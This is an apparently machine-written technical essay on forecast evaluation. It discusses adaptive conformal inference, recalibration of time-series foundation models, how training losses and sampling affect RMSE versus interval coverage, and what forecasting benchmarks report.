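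Two recent measures condense the rolling curve into one number. Cho and Matteson take the root-mean-square gap between rolling coverage over 100 forecasts and the nominal level. For independent, perfect 80% intervals, this would be about 4 percentage points rather than 0. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) reports the largest gap over any window of 100 or 250 consecutive forecasts. This is useful for someone worried about a single bad period, but even for perfect intervals the largest gap is well above zero because of noise, and it grows with the length of the test.

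### Adaptive conformal inference

Ordinary conformal prediction sets interval widths from past errors and assumes that future errors will look like them. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, add a feedback rule that needs no such assumption. The method still takes a quantile of past errors as the half-width, but changes the quantile level after each outcome. Write α for the target miss rate and α(t) for the rate that the method currently aims at, so that the interval uses the 1 − α(t) quantile. The update is

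α(t+1) = α(t) + γ × (α − miss(t))

where miss(t) is 1 if the last interval missed and 0 if it didn't, and γ is a small step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, each miss lowers α(t) by 0.0045, which widens the next interval. Each hit raises it by 0.0005, so nine hits undo one miss.

The guarantee follows from adding up the updates. After T forecasts, α(t) has moved by γ times the difference between the expected number of misses, αT, and the actual number. But α(t) cannot wander far. If it drops below 0, the interval becomes infinitely wide, the next outcome is a hit, and α(t) rises again. If it exceeds 1, the interval is empty, the next outcome is a miss, and α(t) falls. It therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ, which limits the difference between the observed miss rate and the target:

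| observed miss rate − α | ≤ (max(α(1), 1 − α(1)) + γ) / (Tγ)

This holds for any series, whatever shifts it contains, but the guarantee is weak over short periods. With γ = 0.005 and a starting value of 0.1, the bound is 181/T, which is 18 percentage points after 1,000 forecasts. It falls to one point after 18,100 forecasts, or about 72 years of trading days. The bound covers the worst case, and the method usually does much better.

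Gibbs and Candès tested the method on daily stock volatility, using a standard volatility model refitted on the last 1,250 trading days. They measured coverage over 500-day windows and compared it with simulated sequences of independent hits. Coverage of the adaptive intervals stayed within the range of the simulations. Coverage of ordinary conformal intervals strayed far from 90% on the four stocks they show, including Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis. They chose these four from 12 because the ordinary method clearly failed on them, so the comparison shows that the adaptive method can fix such failures but not how common they are.

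The step size γ sets how quickly the method recovers. If the standard deviation of the errors doubles and all the calibration errors date from before the change, coverage drops from 90% to 59%. With γ = 0.005, coverage takes roughly 100 forecasts to climb back to 85%. With γ = 0.05 it takes about ten, but three misses in a row from the starting value then push α(t) below 0, and the next seven intervals are infinitely wide.

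With infinite intervals, even a very bad model can reach the long-run coverage target. If a model is so wrong that every finite interval misses, the update rule settles into a cycle of one finite interval, which misses, and nine infinite ones, which always cover the outcome. Coverage is 90%, as guaranteed, but the forecasts are as useless as those of the trivial forecaster described earlier.

Wang and Girolimetto (2026) note in *conformalForecast* that long-run calibration does not imply correct coverage at each origin, in every local window, or for a whole path of forecasts. They also point out that the guarantee covers one-step forecasts. At horizon h, the method doesn't learn whether an interval missed until h steps later. The usual extension runs a separate update for each horizon, and nobody has established a long-run guarantee for it.

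Quantile tracking, a related rule, changes the half-width directly, widening it by a fixed amount after a miss and narrowing it by a smaller amount after a hit. More elaborate versions have long-run guarantees at each horizon, provided the errors are bounded and the correction for past misses is strong enough. Wang and Girolimetto applied several of these methods to electricity price forecasts for five Australian regions, 15 to 60 minutes ahead. Overall coverage was generally close to the target, but rolling coverage varied between methods and horizons.

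### Using the size of the errors

Adaptive conformal inference and quantile tracking react to whether an interval missed, but not to how far it missed. If the noise suddenly becomes ten times larger, a miss by 15 standard deviations widens the next interval as much as a miss by 0.1.

Cho and Matteson's volatility-corrected intervals use the size of past errors. The method divides each past forecast error by the spread that a foundation model reports. It then fits a GARCH model to these ratios, in which the next variance is a constant plus a share of the latest squared error and a share of the current variance, as in Gneiting's volatile asset. If recent errors have been large relative to the reported spread, the method scales up the next interval's width.

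They tested the method on forecasts from Chronos, Moirai 2 and TimesFM 2.5 for up to 16 steps ahead. The table shows the results for TimesFM 2.5 at steps 1 to 4, with a nominal level of 80%. "Rolling error" is their root-mean-square gap over windows of 100 forecasts, in percentage points.

| Series | Method | Overall coverage | Rolling error | Width relative to the model's own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
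| Bicycle rentals | Model's own | 78% | 7.3 | 1.00 |
| | Adaptive conformal | 79% | 10.8 | 0.95 |
| | Volatility-corrected | 82% | 4.5 | 1.10 |
| Colorado River flow | Model's own | 81% | 9.4 | 1.00 |
| | Adaptive conformal | 81% | 19.2 | 1.38 |
| | Volatility-corrected | 81% | 6.2 | 0.87 |
| Electricity demand | Model's own | 72% | 10.3 | 1.00 |
| | Adaptive conformal | 79% | 16.1 | 1.50 |
| | Volatility-corrected | 79% | 4.8 | 1.19 |
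| Nitrogen dioxide | Model's own | 76% | 8.9 | 1.00 |
| | Adaptive conformal | 77% | 16.0 | 1.14 |
| | Volatility-corrected | 78% | 6.3 | 1.08 |

For river flow, all three methods have the same overall coverage, but their rolling errors range from 6.2 to 19.2 points. For electricity demand, adaptive conformal inference corrects the overall coverage but makes the rolling coverage worse. This is consistent with its guarantee, which applies only to the long-run average. The worse rolling coverage may be partly because a step size of 0.005 makes the method adapt slowly relative to a window of 100 forecasts, although Cho and Matteson tried other step sizes and none consistently came close to their own method. The volatility-corrected rolling errors of 4.5 to 6.3 points are not far above the 4 points expected from chance alone.

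The advantage shrinks at longer horizons because GARCH variance forecasts return to their long-run average within a few steps. At steps 9 to 16, the correction lowers TimesFM's rolling error for electricity from 16.7 to 6.2 points, but only from 8.0 to 7.7 for bicycle rentals and from 9.2 to 9.0 for nitrogen dioxide. The bicycle intervals cover 85% of outcomes at these steps instead of 80%.

### Choosing which past errors to use

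Another way to adapt is to give more weight to past errors from similar conditions. The method of Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Multi-Scale Forecasting and Gate-Localized Conformal Prediction for Multivariate Nonstationary Time Series*, combines models that look back over different lengths of history. A small network, the gate, decides how much each one counts at each moment. The gate's weights serve as a description of current conditions. When the method builds an interval, a past error counts for more if it is recent and if the gate's weights at that time resembled the present ones:

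weight = λ^age × exp(−(distance between gate weights)² / 2τ²)

The parameter λ sets how fast past errors lose weight as they age, and τ sets how similar past conditions must be to current ones for their errors to count. The interval then uses a weighted quantile of the past errors.

The paper proves that coverage at a given moment is at least the nominal level minus the sampling error and the mismatch between the weighted past forecast errors and the current error distribution. Stricter matching reduces the mismatch but leaves fewer past forecast errors for estimating a quantile. The theorem does not show how large the mismatch or the sampling error is in practice.

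The main test forecasts the volatility of 55 Chinese commodity futures, in steps of five minutes. Every interval method uses the same point forecasts, so RMSE is identical and only the intervals differ. The table compares adaptive conformal inference with the version of the new method that calibrates the upper and lower limits separately:

| Horizon (steps) | Adaptive conformal: coverage | Width | Interval score | Gate-localized: coverage | Width | Interval score |
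|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90.0% | 2.75 | 3.98 | 89.9% | 2.59 | 3.72 |
| 12 | 90.1% | 2.47 | 3.08 | 89.3% | 2.12 | 2.69 |
| 24 | 90.2% | 2.71 | 3.35 | 89.5% | 2.14 | 2.70 |
| 48 | 90.7% | 4.22 | 4.79 | 90.8% | 3.06 | 3.48 |
| 96 | 91.4% | 5.32 | 5.85 | 90.2% | 3.49 | 3.94 |

Coverage is close to 90% in every row, but the interval score improves by 7% at 3 steps and by 33% at 96 steps, the longest horizon. Localization may not be the main reason for the gain at 96 steps. A version with equal widths on both sides of the interval scores 6.42 there, worse than adaptive conformal inference, so much of the gain seems to come from treating the two sides separately.

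A second experiment, with a neural network as the forecaster, tests recency and similarity separately. At 48 steps, the interval score is 3.55 with recency alone, 6.22 with similarity alone and 2.93 with both, while the best competing method scores 3.53. On solar power data, the full method improves the score by 3% to 8%. These comparisons use overall coverage, width and the interval score, but not rolling coverage, so they don't show whether the intervals keep their 90% coverage in each set of conditions.

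## Why point accuracy and coverage can rank models differently

RMSE depends on the outcome and the point forecast, while coverage depends on the outcome and the two interval limits, so improving one does not require worsening the other. On the artificial series, y(t) = 0.9 y(t−1) + noise, combining the informed forecaster's one-step-ahead point forecast with the long-run-mean forecaster's interval gives an RMSE of 1.00, the lowest possible, and a coverage of exactly 90%. However, the point forecast lies outside its own interval at about 7% of origins. For example, when the series stands at 5, the point forecast is 4.5 and the interval runs from −3.8 to 3.8.

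In practice, models often rank high on point accuracy but low on coverage, or the reverse. Training, random sampling, scarce data and interval width can all cause this.

### One training loss for two purposes

Many probabilistic models output a mean μ and a variance σ², and their developers train both with one loss, the negative logarithm of the normal density (the Gaussian likelihood loss):

loss = ½ ln σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²) + constant

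The training loss determines how strongly each observation moves the point forecast. Suppose the noise has standard deviation 1 on calm days and 2 on volatile days, and the forecast is off by one standard deviation on each. Squared error moves the forecast in proportion to the error, so the volatile day has twice the influence of the calm one. The Gaussian likelihood divides the error by the predicted variance, which gives 1/1 for the calm day and 2/4 for the volatile day, so the volatile day has half the influence. Pinball loss at level 0.5 uses only the sign of the error, so the two days have equal influence.

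With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, this would not matter, because squared error and the Gaussian likelihood have the same best point forecast, the conditional mean. Real models have to compromise. Suppose the true mean is 0 on calm days and 2 on volatile days, the two kinds are equally common, and the model must issue the same point forecast on both. It then adds normal intervals whose variance matches its squared errors on each kind of day:

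| Loss for the point forecast | Point forecast | RMSE | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 1.00 | 1.87 | 90% |
| Pinball loss at level 0.5 | 0.67 | 1.90 | 90% |
| Gaussian likelihood | 0.26 | 2.01 | 90% |

The model trained with a Gaussian likelihood has an RMSE 7% higher than the one trained with squared error. Its point forecast is close to the true mean on calm days but less accurate on volatile days, when it predicts a larger variance to account for the error. Coverage does not change.

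In a neural network the effect can reinforce itself, as Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022) show in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*. They trained a network on a sine curve of height 0.4 with noise of standard deviation 0.01. With squared error, the network reached the best possible fit after 100,000 updates, but with the Gaussian likelihood it still missed part of the curve after 10 million. The network fits one stretch of the curve first, and its predicted variance there shrinks, so errors on that stretch count for much more than errors elsewhere. On the rest of the curve, the predicted variance includes the error from the poor fit as if it were noise, and those points hardly influence the training.

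Their remedy multiplies each observation's loss by the predicted variance raised to a power β, and treats that factor as a constant during the update. With β = 0 this is the ordinary Gaussian likelihood, and with β = 1 the mean trains as it would under squared error. With β = 0.5 the loss divides each error by the standard deviation instead of the variance. In the example with calm and volatile days, this setting gives a point forecast of 0.67, the same as the pinball loss.

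Seitzer and colleagues compared the losses on 12 standard regression datasets. The table counts the datasets on which each loss was the best or statistically indistinguishable from the best:

| Loss | Among the best on RMSE | Among the best on likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 12 of 12 | no distribution |
| Gaussian likelihood | 5 | 3 |
| β = 0.5 | 7 | 5 |
| Student's t likelihood | 5 | 10 |

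Student's t distribution has heavier tails than the normal. Here it gives better predictive distributions but worse point forecasts, so RMSE and a probabilistic measure rank the models differently. The same happened when the models predicted how a sliding object would move. The Student's t version had a better likelihood than the β = 0.5 version, but its RMSE was 2.4 times as high. The network trained with the plain Gaussian likelihood had neglected the physical interactions, which were the most important cases to predict.

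The pinball loss does not divide by the variance, but models trained with it normally use the median as their point forecast. On skewed data, such as intermittent demand, this raises RMSE however accurate the quantiles are.

### Point forecasts from random draws

Models that generate random future paths usually issue the average of the paths as their point forecast. Suppose the paths come from exactly the right distribution, with variance σ² at some horizon. The average of M independent draws has variance σ²/M around the conditional mean, and the outcome has variance σ² around it, so

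expected squared error = σ² + σ²/M

Averaging M draws therefore gives an RMSE √(1 + 1/M) times the lowest possible. The RMSE is 41% above the lowest possible with one draw, 2.5% above with 20 and 0.5% above with 100. For the informed forecaster six steps ahead, where the lowest possible RMSE is 1.943, the RMSE is 2.75 with one draw, 1.99 with 20 and 1.95 with 100.

A model that draws independent samples from the true distribution of the outcome given the past can have perfect coverage, because the outcome is one more draw from that distribution. With 19 samples, the outcome is equally likely to take any of 20 ranks, so it falls between the lowest and highest sample exactly 90% of the time. The average of those 19 samples has an RMSE 2.6% above the minimum.

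When the point forecast is the mean of only a few draws, understating uncertainty can also lower a model's RMSE. If the draws have half the correct spread, the squared error added by sampling is a quarter as large. With five draws, RMSE is 9.5% above the minimum for the correct distribution and 2.5% above it for the one with half the spread, but the narrower distribution's 90% intervals cover only 59% of outcomes. A tester can avoid this problem by drawing at least 100 paths or, where the model can compute its mean exactly, by scoring that mean.

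### Data held back for calibration

Conformal intervals need errors from data that the model was not fitted to, and holding data back makes the point forecasts worse. In the earlier example of a random walk with a trend, the forecaster estimates the slope by averaging the last 50 changes, and the RMSE 24 steps ahead is 5.96. A 90% conformal interval needs at least nine calibration errors, which at horizon 24 take up 32 observations even if the forecast windows overlap. That leaves only 18 changes for estimating the slope, and the RMSE rises by 26% to 7.48. One step ahead, holding back the same data raises the RMSE by only 1.7%.

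The forecaster can refit the model on all 50 changes after setting the width. This recovers the lost accuracy, but the intervals tend to be too wide because their width was set for the weaker model. Pretrained foundation models do not train on the user's series, so holding back data shortens the test period rather than reducing the training data.

### Coverage bought with width

A model with large errors can reach the nominal coverage with wide intervals. Suppose model A's errors are 20% larger than necessary but its intervals allow for this, while model B has the best possible point forecasts and intervals 20% too narrow. If the errors are normal with a smallest possible standard deviation of 1, the results are:

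| Model | RMSE | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.20 | 90% | 3.95 | 4.95 |
| B | 1.00 | 81% | 2.63 | 4.39 |
| B, with intervals widened by 25% | 1.00 | 90% | 3.29 | 4.13 |

A has better coverage, while B has lower RMSE and a better interval score. B's fault is also easier to fix, because multiplying its interval widths by a single factor corrects them, whereas no adjustment to A's intervals improves its point forecasts.

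### Two research traditions

For years, one group of researchers designed neural networks for point forecasts hundreds of steps ahead, while another designed models that generate whole distributions, mostly for 24 to 30 steps. Zhang, Wen and colleagues (2023) tested both kinds of model on the same tasks in *ProbTS*. They measured distributions by the CRPS and point forecasts by the normalized mean absolute error (NMAE), the sum of the absolute errors divided by the sum of the absolute outcomes. The results below are for PatchTST, a point forecaster, and CSDI, a diffusion model that builds random paths by gradually removing noise. PatchTST issues a single number, so its CRPS equals its NMAE.

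| Task | Steps ahead | PatchTST, both measures | CSDI, NMAE | CSDI, CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange rates | 30 | 0.010 | 0.011 | 0.008 |
| Solar power | 24 | 0.496 | 0.484 | 0.366 |
| Electricity | 24 | 0.067 | 0.065 | 0.050 |
| Road traffic | 24 | 0.202 | 0.176 | 0.146 |
| Wikipedia page views | 30 | 0.257 | 0.259 | 0.219 |
| Transformer data (ETTm1) | 96 | 0.272 | 0.308 | 0.236 |
| Transformer data (ETTm1) | 336 | 0.323 | 0.419 | 0.322 |
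| Transformer data (ETTm1) | 720 | 0.353 | 0.578 | 0.448 |

On the transformer data at 96 steps, PatchTST had the better point forecasts and CSDI the better CRPS. By 720 steps, CSDI was worse on both. It also needed so much time and memory at long horizons that Zhang and colleagues could not run it on some datasets. The probabilistic models that forecast one step at a time did even worse as their errors accumulated. TimeGrad, for instance, had a CRPS of 0.522 on the transformer data at 96 steps.

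The CRPS columns exaggerate how much the generative models add, because they score PatchTST's point forecasts as if they had no uncertainty. For normal errors of known spread, the CRPS is 1/√2, or 71%, of the mean absolute error. If PatchTST's errors met this assumption, adding a predictive distribution would cut its CRPS at 96 steps from 0.272 to about 0.19, well below CSDI's 0.236. The assumption favors PatchTST, but the result suggests putting a distribution around a good point forecast rather than choosing between point and probabilistic methods.

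### Fixing the mean first

Madhusudhanan and colleagues (2026) train a point forecaster, SimpleTM, with squared error and then freeze it. A second model learns the distribution of the errors around the frozen forecast by stretching a normal distribution centred on zero with odd functions, for which f(−u) = −f(u). The resulting error distribution is symmetric around zero, so the mean of the full forecast is exactly the original point forecast and doesn't have to be estimated from random draws.

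The study compares this method with versions that change one thing at a time, and with K²VAE, an earlier model that generates random paths. Lower is better on both measures:

| Method | Transformer data, 336 steps: NMAE | CRPS | Solar power, 24 steps: NMAE | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution, mean and variance trained together | 0.349 | 0.330 | 0.599 | 0.477 |
| Normal distribution, mean first | 0.314 | 0.249 | 0.583 | 0.471 |
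| Odd functions, mean first | 0.314 | 0.246 | 0.583 | 0.456 |
| Same, but without the oddness condition | 0.319 | 0.245 | 0.629 | 0.456 |
| K²VAE | 0.339 | 0.270 | 0.531 | 0.413 |

On the transformer data, training the mean first lowers the NMAE by 10% and the CRPS by 25%, with the same network and type of distribution. Most of the gain comes from training the mean separately, and the more flexible distribution adds little. Without the oddness condition, the second model can shift the mean. On the solar data, this raises the NMAE by 8% but leaves the CRPS unchanged, so a tester who looked only at the CRPS would miss the loss of point accuracy.

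The solar results also show the method's weakness, which is that freezing the mean leaves a poor point forecast uncorrected. K²VAE has a 9% lower NMAE on that dataset and a lower CRPS. The method also assumes symmetric errors, so it does not suit skewed quantities unless the forecaster uses a variant that needs more computation. The comparisons use CRPS, NMAE and the energy score, so they do not establish that the intervals have the right coverage.

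Wang, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *ProbRes*, add a separate model for volatility:

1. Train any point forecasting model and compute its errors.
2. Train a second point forecasting model to predict the logarithm of the squared errors from past ones. This gives a typical error size for each time step.
3. Divide each error by its predicted size, and store the results.
4. To forecast, draw stored values at random, multiply them by the predicted sizes, and add them to the point forecasts one step at a time.

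Predicting a logarithm biases the error sizes by a constant factor, but the bias cancels because step 3 divides by the biased size and step 4 multiplies by it. With several variables, the method draws all their errors at one time step together, which preserves the correlations between them.

Wang and colleagues motivate the second model with a series whose best point forecast is always 0 and whose variance is 1 + 0.5x² when the latest value is x. A normal 90% interval based on the overall variance, which is 2, covers 98% of outcomes when x is 0 but only 56% when x is 4. The RMSE is the same with or without a volatility model. The stored errors come from the training data, where, as Chatfield warned, neural networks can have much smaller errors than on new data. The intervals would then be too narrow.

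### Recalibration

Recalibration corrects a model's stated probabilities after training, using the share of past outcomes that fell below each predicted quantile. If 5% of outcomes fell below the predicted 2% quantile, the forecaster relabels it as the 5% quantile. Isotonic recalibration does this for all levels at once by fitting a curve that never decreases. Recalibration doesn't change the model or a point forecast issued separately, so it can improve coverage without changing RMSE.

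If the point forecast is the median of the distribution, recalibration moves it along with the other quantiles. The forecaster in the section on coverage is always 1 too high one step ahead, but its intervals are wide enough to cover 90% of outcomes. Half of all outcomes fall below its stated 24% quantile. Recalibration makes that value the new median, which removes the bias and lowers the RMSE from 1.41 to 1.00.

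*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models*, from November 2026, tested recalibration on 14 models. For each dataset, the study fitted the correction on the earliest 20% of the forecast windows and tested it on the rest. This required at least 50 windows, which left 42 of the 55 dataset configurations. Isotonic recalibration cut the pooled calibration error by 37%, the horizon-wise error by 19% and the error conditional on the predicted quantile by 15%. The gains varied widely between models:

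| Model | Pooled error | Horizon-wise error | Conditional error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sundial | −58% | −39% | −34% |
| TimesFM-2.5 | −51% | −29% | −26% |
| Chronos-2 | −40% | −17% | −15% |
| TiRex | −16% | −5% | −6% |
| Moirai-Large | −12% | −1% | −2% |

Recalibration narrows the differences in coverage between models because the models with the largest errors gained most. For example, on daily traffic speeds in Seattle, it raised the coverage of Chronos-2's 90% intervals from 77% to 91%. However, the horizon-wise error fell for only 62% of the model-dataset pairs.

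The pooled error fell by 37% when the study used the earliest windows for calibration, and by 67% when it picked the calibration windows at random. Random windows come from the same periods as the test windows, and a forecaster working in real time has no calibration data from those periods.

### Why one correction cannot fit every horizon

The correction in these tests uses one curve for all horizons, so if a model's faults differ by horizon, the curve averages over them. For example, the fixed-width forecaster's 90% intervals, with half-width 1.645, cover 90% of outcomes one step ahead and 53% at 24 steps. To bring pooled coverage across these two horizons to 90%, a single correction has to widen both intervals to a half-width of 2.96. Coverage is then 99.7% at one step and 80.3% at 24 steps, so the long-horizon intervals are still too narrow, and the one-step intervals, which were correct,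 are now 80% too wide.

*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* proves a general limit on recalibrating all horizons with a single curve. At each quantile level, the curve moves the coverage of every horizon in the same direction, so if coverage is too high at one horizon and too low at another, correcting one worsens the other. The horizon gap is the horizon-wise calibration error minus the pooled error. After recalibration with any single curve, the horizon-wise error is at least half the original gap. Under mild conditions, there is a curve that removes the pooled error entirely, but it can make the conditional error much worse. In the paper's experiments, the horizon gap grew by 24% after recalibration.

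A separate recalibration curve for each horizon would remove this limit but needs more data. With 50 windows of 48 steps, the earliest 20% of windows give 480 outcomes for fitting one shared curve but only ten for fitting each separate curve. Grouping neighbouring horizons is a possible compromise. Errors that depend on the forecast need a correction that also depends on it. On the air pollution data, for example, Moirai-Small made opposite errors when it predicted peaks and when it predicted clean air, and recalibration left both almost unchanged.

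### What the benchmarks report

Most published rankings come from a few public benchmarks, and none of the following has coverage among its main measures:

| Benchmark | Point forecasts | Distributions |
|---|---|---|
| TFB | RMSE, MSE, MAE, MASE and four percentage measures | none |
| ProbTS | mainly NMAE | CRPS |
| GIFT-Eval | MASE | CRPS |
| fev-bench | MASE | weighted quantile loss |

TFB, from Qiu and colleagues, does not score intervals, so it cannot distinguish the informed forecaster from the fixed-width one. It also computes each measure for each test window and then averages the results, so its RMSE is the average of the per-window RMSEs rather than the square root of the mean squared error pooled across windows.

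When *GIFT-Eval* appeared in 2024, it used percentage error for point forecasts and the CRPS, which scores the whole forecast distribution, for probabilistic ones. The two measures could rank models very differently. On sales data, Moirai-Base had the lowest percentage error, at 0.67 times that of a seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from one season earlier. TFT, a neural network trained on each dataset, had 0.76. On the CRPS the order reversed, with 0.36 for TFT and 0.52 for Moirai-Base. Part of this difference may arise because percentage error favours forecasts that are too low.

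The benchmark has since replaced percentage error with MASE. According to *Kairos* (2025), the benchmark's official protocol divides each task's scores by those of the seasonal naive forecast and takes the geometric mean over tasks. *$t_0$* (2026) specifies that MASE is for the median forecast. *EIDOS* (2026) describes fev-bench, whose weighted quantile loss divides the summed pinball losses by the total size of the series. Neither benchmark includes RMSE in its main scores, so neither penalizes the bias of a model that forecasts medians near zero on intermittent demand.

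The CRPS depends only weakly on the interval limits in the form that these benchmarks use. *Revisiting the Generic Transformer* (2026) notes that GIFT-Eval approximates it by a sum over a finite set of quantile levels. With the nine levels from 0.1 to 0.9 and a correct normal forecast, the five levels from 0.3 to 0.7 supply 67% of the score, and the two limits of the 80% interval supply 13%. Moving only those two limits inwards until the interval covers 65% of outcomes makes the score 0.9% worse. For comparison, *$t_0$* reports a 4.1% lower CRPS for the second version of its model than for the first. A leaderboard can therefore place a model with badly wrong intervals near the top, and forecast quantiles below 10% or above 90% don't affect the ranking.

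### What a comparison table should contain

A useful table has one row for each model and horizon, with at least one short horizon and one long one, and reports important variables separately. It should include a simple benchmark such as the last value or the seasonal naive forecast, tested on the same origins. The columns would be:

| Column | What it adds |
|---|---|
| RMSE, and its ratio to the simple benchmark's | Accuracy of the mean forecast, in the units of the data and relative to how hard the series is |
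| Coverage at two levels, such as 50% and 90%, with standard errors that allow for overlapping forecasts | Whether the stated probabilities hold, and how far chance could explain a difference |
| Average interval width | Whether a model reached its coverage with needlessly wide intervals |
| Interval score | A ranking that combines width and misses |
| CRPS | Quality of the whole distribution |
| Lowest coverage over a moving window | Bad periods that the average hides |

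If the user needs whole paths or several variables together, the table should add joint coverage or a score for the relevant combination, such as total demand. A note should give the type of point forecast (mean or median), the number of draws used to compute it, the number and spacing of test origins, and each model's input length and training cutoff date.

Which metric matters most depends on how the forecast will be used. RMSE deserves the most weight when someone acts on a single number and large errors do disproportionate harm, or when the user adds forecasts up. The mean of a total is the sum of the means, but medians don't generally add this way. If a firm has 1,000 spare parts, each with a mean demand of 1.5 and a median of 0, adding the medians gives a total forecast of 0, while adding the means gives the correct mean total of 1,500.

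Coverage deserves more weight when people act on the interval limits. If a monitoring system raises an alarm whenever a reading leaves its 99% interval, the false alarm rate depends on the interval's coverage, not on the point forecast. Coverage in each period matters as well as overall coverage, because clustered alarms overwhelm the people who answer them.

For decisions about stock and reserves, one forecast limit is enough, and costs determine which quantile it should be. If each unit of unmet demand costs 9 and each unsold unit costs 1, the best amount to stock is the 90% quantile of demand, and the cost is ten times the pinball loss at level 0.9. In that case, pinball loss at that level is a better criterion than RMSE or coverage.

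When two models are close, the choice also depends on whether the intervals can be corrected. Intervals that are too narrow by the same factor at every horizon need only rescaling, if there are enough past forecasts to estimate the factor. A user who can rescale them should choose the model with the better point forecasts, such as model B above, and correct its intervals. Otherwise, the user should choose by the interval score and reject any model whose coverage falls far short at the horizon that matters.
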